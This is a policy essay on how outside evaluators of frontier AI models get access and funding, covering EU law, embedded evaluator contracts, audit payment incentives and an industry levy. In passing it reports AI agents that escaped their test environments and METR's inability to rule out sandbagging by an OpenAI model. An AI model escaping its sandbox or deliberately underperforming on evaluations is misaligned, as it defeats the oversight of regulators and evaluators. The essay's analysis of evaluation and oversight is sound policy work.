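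In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Risto Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked for evaluation periods matched to a model's complexity and explicit access to versions both with and without safeguards. The final text sets no minimum evaluation period and does not mention versions without safeguards, although employee-level access would normally include them.

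Uuk also wanted the independence test for experts to count research funding and computing access, as well as formal contracts. He proposed that appointed experts have no current ties of this kind to any provider of general-purpose models, so a researcher who relies on a developer's free credits might have to give them up before working for the Commission. As more academics accepted free access, fewer could serve without giving it up. The final text counts shared resources and contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and it requires a declaration of interests.

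These powers became usable on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office began by sending formal requests for information in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to developers and covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

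By November the companies had answered the first set of questions, and the AI Office was analysing their replies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. As of mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The article also describes a dispute over whether the Act covers tests on models not yet on the market. Specialists doubt that it does, but a Commission official argued that it can apply when a model escapes and affects the EU market.

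None of these accounts describes an order to open a model, so nobody yet knows what one would cost a developer. The Commission may also do some of the hosting itself. It is building secure test environments for examining advanced models and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Unlike the Code, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request platform data, does not let the company choose the researchers.

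A researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that they can keep the data secure, explain why they need it, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. If the coordinator in the platform's home country approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request, and the platform must provide access within a reasonable period.

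The platform has 15 days to object, and may do so only if it does not have the data or if handing the data over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

Article 40 sets no fee for researchers and gives platforms no right to compensation, so platforms pay to extract the data and run the interface, and researchers pay their own costs. Public regulators pay for the vetting, and the Commission funds its share of that work with a supervisory fee it charges the largest platforms.

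Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, point out that the EU's definition of a research organisation may make groups that also do advocacy ineligible, and advocacy is common among people who study social effects. By February 2024, two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had asked Microsoft for data that included public use of its Copilot assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Their request shows that outsiders saw Article 40 early on as a way to get data on generative AI. It is little evidence of how well the procedure works, because the delegated act with the detailed rules only came into force in October 2025.

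Article 40 is a good model for vetting researchers who want access to frontier AI, but a weak one for handling the cost. A platform pays once to export a dataset that a researcher can analyse for years, whereas a developer pays for every prompt. Platforms can therefore accept a rule that sets no limit on volume, but a developer required to run its largest model without limit for any approved researcher could not predict the bill. A law that copied Article 40 would also need a quota.

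### Voluntary programmes in 2024 and 2026

Most of the free access researchers receive comes from voluntary programmes. Harrington and Vermeulen surveyed six developers in spring 2024 and updated the results that August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection took applications for subsidised API access. Google and Midjourney had no such programme of their own, although some developers also gave credits through the public NAIRR pilot. Anthropic reviewed applications roughly every four weeks, and OpenAI took four to six weeks. It was somewhat unclear how either company chose among applicants.

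Researchers often could not get base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants), whole model families, or details of the filters around a model. No developer shared information about how people used its models. Some developers brought in outsiders to test models before release, mostly for risks they already cared about, such as biosecurity, and under strict confidentiality.

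The sums have since grown. IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists* describes ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which OpenAI launched in July 2026. Selected faculty and postdoctoral researchers get roughly the equivalent of a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro subscription, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, with higher usage limits. Each may invite up to four colleagues from their institution. OpenAI planned to admit 10,000 people that summer and reach 100,000 through 2027. The programme is part of a pledge of more than $250 million for outside science over the same period.

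If membership rose steadily from 10,000 to 100,000 over 18 months, it would average 55,000 seats. At list price, those seats would be worth $198 million, about four-fifths of a $250 million pledge. OpenAI's marginal cost would be lower, and the company says one round of improvements to the code that serves its models raised efficiency by more than 15%.

The seats are mainly useful to scientists who want help with their own subjects. The tools cover genetics, protein modelling and drug discovery, and the weights stay closed. Bucknall and Trager found that even black-box research depends on automating thousands of prompts, so a chat subscription may be less useful than the 2024 API credits to someone who studies the model itself. Critics quoted by IBTimes UK call the programme a way of distributing the product, since researchers who get used to ChatGPT may keep using it after the free period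 ends. That is a guess, but it does explain why a company would give away seats more readily than access to activations.

The routes compare as follows:

| Route | What the developer gives | To whom | Depth | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, before release | Access, information, time and a computing budget | Qualified outside evaluators | Up to activations and gradients, "as appropriate" | Developer |
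| EU Code, after release | Free use of the strongest version and the one with fewest safeguards | Outside evaluators who apply | Prompts, replies and chain of thought | Developer, using published criteria |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Whatever the Commission's decision specifies | The Commission or its experts | Up to weights and employee-level access | Commission |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Platform data | Vetted researchers | Data about the service | National regulators |
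| Credit programmes, 2024 | Subsidised API use | Researchers who apply | Same as a customer | Developer |
| OpenAI's academic programme, 2026 | A seat worth about $200 a month | Faculty and postdocs | Same as a customer | OpenAI |

### Where free access breaks down

A developer that must provide free access has a reason to provide little of it. The obvious fix is a minimum quota, set in tokens of a named model so that price increases cannot reduce it. The Code already determines which model to name, since its free-access duty covers the most capable version on the market.

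A quota set as a share of the developer's total output would also adjust to the developer's size. Suppose a company serves one trillion tokens a day, and a law reserves 0.1% of them for researchers, or one billion tokens. The study of software bugs used 2,500 attempts at 2.1 million tokens each, or 5.25 billion tokens. That is a little over five days of the quota, so about 70 such studies could run in a year. To address the objection that chips are sometimes fully used, a rule could count the quota over a year instead of each day.

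Slow approval matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a model may be out of date by the time a project starts. The Code sets no deadline for answering an application. A drafter could borrow the 15-day limits in Article 40, but those apply to platforms' objections and the regulator's decisions on them, which come after the slower work of vetting. Developers can reply that applicants are partly to blame for the delay. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, when the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, sought early access to new models, companies complained that it had not explained how it would run the tests, how long they would take or how it would give feedback. A deadline that starts only once an application is complete would address that complaint.

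Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that policymakers set up a programme run by an independent intermediary. Moving vetting to an outside body would save developers staff time without their having to pay for it, but they would lose the final say over who gets access to their models. Article 40's objection procedure looks like a reasonable compromise, since a company can raise a specific security problem but has to suggest an alternative. The intermediary would need funding, so access would no longer be entirely free to the public.

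Losing access is a more immediate worry for people who probe a model's faults. Harrington and Vermeulen cite Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts doing public-interest research. Suspensions seemed rare, but Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after their owners tested whether its model would reproduce copyrighted material. To the company, a safety researcher trying to break the safeguards looks the same as a criminal doing so.

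Identifying the researchers in advance removes much of that difficulty. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a public contest through special APIs that allowed inappropriate prompts and high volumes. Participants worked on secure laptops and had an agreed way to report faults. The Code's ban on retaliation gives evaluators similar protection for longer, and a research mandate could extend it to researchers.

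Logging is harder to settle because developers and evaluators have opposite interests. Developers want a record of who did what, and Charnock and colleagues list audit trails among the safeguards that make deeper access possible. OpenAI and Microsoft have caught a hacking group by watching what its members typed. Evaluators don't want a company to see their tests, because it can then prepare for them. The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission have logging switched off. A legislator would be unlikely to give every academic the same privilege, so logs held by a neutral party are probably the best researchers could get.

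The argument for deeper access is that evaluators miss things when their access is shallow. Uuk cites the evaluation nonprofit METR, which tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model and could not rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR also lacked information it needed to interpret the results. A mandate could specify the depth of access it requires, as the Code does for the model version with the fewest safeguards.

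Developers object most strongly to this remedy, and their security concerns have merit. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, and that an honest evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. They propose time-limited accounts, access restricted to what each task needs, non-disclosure agreements and supervised rooms. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits might outweigh the costs. But companies that volunteer choose the evaluators and the depth of access, so their participation shows little about whether the benefits outweigh the costs when an evaluator they did not choose wants access to activations. Without a fee, the developer also pays for every safeguard.

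Providing access takes a larger share of small developers' revenue, because much of the cost is fixed. The four employees and secure room in the previous section's example cost $2.6 million a year, which is 0.013% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 13% for one with $20 million. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. But the AI Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the typical US threshold, and the chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed that number within a few years.

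They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of capability as well as computing, and give companies a quick way to contest the label. A revenue threshold would protect small firms more directly, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Basing the duty on capability and the size of the quota on revenue would avoid this. For now, small signatories that struggle with the free-access duty may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources", so taxpayers could pay part of the cost the Code assigns to the developer.

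## Who pays the outside evaluators

When a developer provides free access, it bears its own costs, but someone still has to pay the evaluators' salaries. At the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for a developer's own staff, six evaluators who spend a year inside one company cost $2.4 million. In 2026, either developers or donors paid such salaries. Some developers hired their own reviewers, much as a listed company hires its auditor. In other cases, donors funded a nonprofit, and the developer supplied only access and computing.

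### The developer hires its reviewer

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would write the first arrangement into US law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would set up two kinds of review and assign them by company size.

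The yearly audit applies to "large" frontier developers, meaning companies that, with their affiliates, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Each would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings. It may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.

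The auditor gets timely access to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs. In return, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These rules slow the work down, but the developer pays for the auditor's extra time. A nonprofit that funded its own work under the same rules would have to pay for that time itself.

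The audit report must name the people who did the work, describe their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO). While an auditor under the bill checks whether the company kept to its framework, an IVO assesses whether the framework is good enough, and covers risks from models the company uses only internally. The IVO must report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees the report. The report must describe any material limits the developer places on the IVO's access.

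The rules on conflicts are stricter for IVOs than for auditors. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would license an IVO only after finding that it had shown its independence from the AI industry. Licensed IVOs would report their funding sources and revenue and check their own staff and leadership for conflicts. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict rules. The Under Secretary would revoke a licence if a change compromised the IVO's independence. The Under Secretary would also revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

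Congress would monitor the IVO market through a yearly report by the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the report as covering the state of the market, the IVOs' independence from the industry and ways to protect that independence. A separate registration fee would pay only for the government's register of developers, so the IVOs would still depend on the companies that retain them.

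The bill's definitions do not include "financial interest", which leaves a gap in the rule for auditors. A shareholding surely counts, but a large commercial contract might not. An auditing firm could therefore sell consulting services to a developer, or buy its products in bulk, and argue that neither side had a financial interest in the other. Such a firm would find it harder to pass the IVO test, which requires independence from the whole industry.

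The bill's supporters see competition between reviewers as a strength. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill because it sets one public standard, lets competing organizations improve their methods and lets the government withdraw licences. Competition for clients can also reward the least demanding reviewers, and the licence is the bill's main protection against that.

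In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could be combined with others in time for a floor vote in December.

If it passed, it would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting requirements on frontier developers, according to the summary from Trahan's office, which names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws affected. When a state law requires an audit and names no other payer, the developer pays, as it would under the federal proposal.

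In their 2025 versions, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and its AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Both bills provided for fees from the certifiers or auditors to cover the state's administrative costs, which the reviewers would probably have passed on to their clients. Neither bill offered public money for the reviews themselves. Developers would therefore likely have paid for them, although they could have avoided the cost of SB 813's voluntary certification by not applying.

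### Charity pays

The nonprofit METR is the main example of the second arrangement. It has long declined payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in 2024. Donors often pay commitments out over several years, so these figures don't show how much its yearly budget has grown. At $400,000 per evaluator per year, $71 million would fund about 177 years of one evaluator's work, and $13.6 million would fund 34.

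Money on this scale gives METR some choice over what it researches. It plans to use the new funds to study autonomous capabilities, track whether AI is speeding up its own development, test monitoring systems and investigate incidents. In this work METR is more like a researcher than an auditor, because no company or law sets the topics. It still needs a developer's permission for anything beyond black-box access.

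METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows that who pays matters little when the developer controls access. METR refused payment from OpenAI. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit did the work, under the seven agreed questions and redaction rights described earlier. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Six days for three people is 18 working days, which would cost about $29,000 in salaries at the assumed rate and 250 working days a year, less than the list price of the GPT-5.5 study of software bugs.

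The investigators had far more material than three people could read. They acknowledge in their report that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A larger budget would have paid for more readers, but only OpenAI could have given them more days of access or let them query the main model. *Mother Jones* is a critical source, and its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the number of days and the use of AI agents are matters of record.

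AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, also relies on donations. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to develop standards for auditing frontier developers. *Fortune* reported at the time that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million. The donors included Fathom and some current and former employees of AI companies, but no executives.

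A donation from an employee who holds company shares is a much weaker tie than a fee from the company, because the employee can't hire a different auditor next year. But charitable money can still come from the industry. Disclosure is a reasonably good safeguard as long as there are many donors and none gives enough to direct the work.

Charity could probably pay for close study of the few largest developers. Six embedded evaluators at each of five companies would cost $12 million a year at the assumed rate, and METR's commitments alone would cover that for almost six years. But charity would be a poor basis for a legal duty, because a legislature can't order donors to fund the yearly audits it requires of developers, and donors may lose interest long before the law expires.

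### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same with "employee-like access". On 29 September, leading US developers pledged in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the question of who should fund these evaluators remained unanswered. By late November Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced contracts.

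On 18 September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture will attack Anthropic's newest models in tests, assess whether they behave as intended and check their safeguards. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. It said in the announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

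Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with Anthropic apart from the evaluation fee. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, almost three times what METR raised in its six months. Even if only a small part of that pays for evaluation, it could support more staff than any of the nonprofits can. Anthropic said it would prefer another payer, but it has created the clearest case of a reviewer with several financial ties to its client.

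Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions within narrow limits, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content.

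Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that, to be independent, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR easily meets the second condition if it keeps to its usual policy of refusing fees. Accenture is harder to judge because a firm of its size may not need Anthropic's money but would notice losing it.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that METR's team also works separately from colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic, and that those colleagues can't see its findings. Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't choose the examiner or end the examination.

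OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement covers model alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and has sections on disclosing conflicts and on cool-off periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

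Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the clearest payment terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI, which will cover the computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace. Of the four bills described at the start, OpenAI therefore pays for computing, hosting and its own staff, and Transluce pays for the evaluators' time.

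The table compares four of the contracts.

| Evaluator and developer | Work | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment by six embedded staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | The lowest of three access tiers | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
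| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff study for four months whether models work against their developer | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the employees they may interview | Redactions of confidential information; claims from staff interviews need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

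METR's first assessment at OpenAI will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will set its own priorities within the run OpenAI selects and the access they agree on. Of the OpenAI contracts, this one comes closest to letting an outside evaluator choose what to study.

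Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although Goodfire will publish some results. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is accurate, Goodfire has shown that it values its independence. Readers would still want the takeover offer disclosed next to Goodfire's findings, because a reviewer has a reason to please a client that may one day buy it.

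The publishing terms are better than the access terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined, and will document its working conditions against a published AI Evaluator Forum standard. These terms don't prevent an evaluator from saying who paid it, and Transluce did so before starting work.

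Critics focus on the assessors' limited access. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI's reply fairly describes a pilot, but the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised in September.

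Employees' willingness to talk also matters. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, remaining employees might now hesitate to speak candidly to evaluators, and payment rules would not fix that.

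### How payment can bias a review

The objection to letting developers pay is that a reviewer who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year. Even if nobody offers a bribe, the company replaces strict reviewers with lenient ones, and after a few years the lenient ones hold most of the contracts.

The best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions, and normally each plant chooses and pays its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In the control group the usual system continued. For the other 233 plants they changed four things for two years:

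- they assigned the auditors at random
- they paid them a fixed fee from a central pool
- they sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements
- in the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were picking convenient numbers. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

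The experiment made all its changes at once, so its results can't separate the effect of the new payer from that of the repeated measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, because a second technician can put a probe in the same chimney. A regulator has no equivalent instrument for checking whether an IVO was right to call a developer's framework adequate. A lenient AI reviewer would be harder to catch, so the Gujarat results probably understate how hard it is to verify such judgments, even if frontier developers are more honest than the plants were.

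Credit ratings better isolate the effect of who pays. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were paying, then rose after the switch until the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the temptation to inflate ratings was greatest. This was not a randomised experiment, and something else about Standard & Poor's could have changed in 1974, but it is hard to explain otherwise why the rise was concentrated in those bonds.

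In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how reviews of AI companies could work. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit should cover the whole organisation, including models used only internally. They propose four assurance levels, each giving more confidence in the findings than the one below, and recommend the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise if standards slip as the number of auditors grows.

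Their scheme makes it more important who pays, because a higher level of assurance requires more people, more time and more access. If the developer pays, a more thorough reviewer earns more from that client and has more to lose. Unless the payment rules prevent it, the most important reviews would then make reviewers the most financially dependent on the developer.

One response is to separate payment from results, as the FRONTIER Act does for yearly audits. This is easy to include and prevents the most blatant abuse, a bonus for a clean report. But a company can still comply by paying its auditor in full after a critical report and then hiring another firm. Listed US companies must disclose when they change auditors and whether they disagreed with the previous one. A simple addition would be to require a similar notice to the Commerce Department, which would make it visible when a company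 drops a strict auditor.

Rotation limits how long a reviewer can keep a client, which gives the reviewer less reason to please it. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand over after five years, and EU rules generally make companies change audit firms after ten. Rotation works less well where only a handful of organisations have the skills. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a new team would spend much of its first year learning how a developer's systems work. Changing the lead evaluator while keeping the organisation, as US auditors do, would lose less knowledge, but the organisation would still have a financial interest in keeping the client.

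Licensing adds something to lose on the other side. Suppose an IVO has N clients and each client's future fees are worth V. If a strict report costs it that client with probability q, strictness has an expected cost of q × V. If a lenient report costs it the licence with probability p, leniency has an expected cost of p × N × V, since it would lose every client. Leniency is cheaper whenever:

q > p × N

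An IVO with three clients and a 1% chance of losing its licence does better financially by being lenient if a strict report has more than a 3% chance of losing it the client. Under the FRONTIER Act, the chance of losing a licence is likely to be low if the government learns about bad reviews mainly when a model's protections fail, because serious failures are rare. If officials repeated enough of each IVO's checks to raise that chance to 20%, the threshold would rise to 60%. The repeated measurements in Gujarat served the same purpose. The calculation ignores professional pride and reputation, which restrain many reviewers, but a licensing scheme shouldn't have to rely on them.

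Having a third party assign the reviewer protects independence most, because the developer can't reward a favorable review with another contract. The Gujarat reform included this. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign credit rating agencies to some financial products, but the final law replaced this with a study. The European Commission can already appoint its own experts under the AI Act, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets each developer choose among licensed IVOs.

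Developers could object that an assigned reviewer may lack the right skills or work for a competitor, and both are real concerns when so few organisations are qualified. An assigning body could address them by letting a developer reject a reviewer for a stated security or conflict-of-interest reason, much as platforms can object to data requests under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. If the developer negotiated the reviewer's fee and paid it directly, the reviewer would again be under some pressure to please the developer. The assigning body would therefore have to set the fee and pay it from money that no single developer controls.

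## A levy on the industry

Under a levy, every company in an industry owes a share of a common cost whether or not it likes the reviewers' findings, so it can't use its payments to reward lenient reviewers or punish strict ones. The money could pay evaluators assigned by a neutral body, or it could cover the computing, staff support and salaries for research that outsiders design themselves. The EU already charges large online platforms a levy, New York will start charging frontier developers in January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act would add a small federal fee. All three charges are meant to fund government oversight, and none is meant to fund outside research.

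### From budget to bill

Somebody first sets a budget for the year. They then pick a base, meaning the quantity that decides how much each company owes, such as revenue or training compute. They divide the budget in proportion to the base, collect the charges, and hand the money to whoever allocates it. The division follows one formula:

a firm's charge = budget × (the firm's base ÷ the total base of all firms)

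Take a budget of $50 million and three firms:

| Firm | Revenue | Charge by revenue | Share of training compute | Charge by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $30 million | 30% | $15 million |
| B | $30 billion | $15 million | 30% | $15 million |
| C | $10 billion | $5 million | 40% | $20 million |

Firm C could be a young company that trains very large models but has few customers so far. Its charge quadruples when the base changes from revenue to compute, while firm A's halves. Companies would therefore contest the choice of base at least as strongly as the size of the budget.

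Based on the earlier figures, a project using remote access might cost $168,500, made up of $36,000 in developer staff time, $32,500 in computing at list price and $100,000 for a year of a researcher's salary. At that cost, the $50 million levy would pay for almost 300 projects a year, or about 100 at each firm. These are assumed costs for black-box work, and a project that needed a secure room would cost far more.

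A levy can also use a fixed rate instead of a fixed budget. Each firm then pays, say, 0.05% of its revenue, and the fund grows or shrinks with the industry. A fixed budget suits researchers better, since a three-year project needs money in its third year, but officials have to estimate their costs in advance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks and charges them for it, will cut its rates by 25% for 2027 after its surplus outgrew its budget needs, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OCC Reduces Assessment Rates For National Banks And Federal Savings Associations* (2026). A levy law should specify what happens to a surplus. For research, carrying it over makes more sense than refunding it, because the number of good applications varies from year to year.

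Developers might also ask to pay in kind, with model credits. If the levy counted credits at list price and the developer's marginal cost were 40% of that price, firm A could settle its $30 million charge with credits that cost it $12 million. Researchers also can't pay salaries with credits. A levy that accepted credits would need to limit them to part of the charge and value them below list price.

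### Choosing a base that companies can't game

Under a fixed budget, a firm that understates its base shifts part of its cost to its rivals. If firm C reported compute of 30 units instead of its true 40, the total would fall from 100 to 90 and each firm would pay about $16.7 million. C would save $3.3 million, and A and B would each pay $1.7 million more. A and B have a reason to complain, but they can't see C's training records, so someone with access to them has to check its report.

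Worldwide revenue of the whole corporate group is the hardest figure to falsify, because financial auditors already check it and shareholders want it to be high. But it is a poor measure of a company's AI activity. A conglomerate with $400 billion in revenue, mostly from advertising, would pay 20 times as much as an AI company with $20 billion, even if the AI company trained the larger model. Counting only AI revenue would be fairer, but companies would have more influence over the reported figure. A company that adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the price of the package can choose how much of the increase to attribute to AI.

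Profit is a worse base for a levy because a growing company can spend its profit on chips and report a loss. Many AI developers would do this even without a levy.

Training compute tracks the activity that worries regulators, and US frontier laws already use it as a threshold. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act published by the New York State Senate counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A levy would need a more precise count than a threshold does. A developer that uses 5 × 10^26 operations is over the threshold even if its count is off by 20%, but the same error in a compute-based levy would move millions of dollars between firms. A company could also argue that the "original training run" excludes failed experiments and the running of one model to write training data for another,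 both of which can use a great deal of compute.

An outside accountant can at least check a compute figure against spending:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × 3,600)

An Nvidia H200 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $208 million at the $3 rate assumed earlier. A developer that reported this much compute but spent $2 billion on chips would have to show how it used the other chips. It would probably have used most of them to serve customers or run experiments, so the check would catch only large errors.

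Spending on AI development is a good compromise between revenue and compute. The FRONTIER Act uses it as one of the two tests for deciding which companies count as large developers. The bill's text on Rep. Lori Trahan's House website closes the most obvious loophole by counting amounts paid or incurred "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized". A company that buys its chips spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, while a company that rents them records the expense at once, but the accounting method doesn't change the total under the bill. The bill also adds up spending over 36 months, so a company gains little by delaying one large purchase past the end of the year.

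The definition wasn't meant for a levy, though, and it has two problems as a base. It includes spending on security and evaluation, so a developer that tested its models more thoroughly would pay more. Exempting that spending would fix this but would tempt companies to relabel ordinary engineering as security. The same chips could also count twice, once when a cloud company builds a data centre for AI development and again when a developer rents it. A levy would have to charge only one of the two companies, and charging the developer is simpler because the developer decides what to train.

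### New York's assessment

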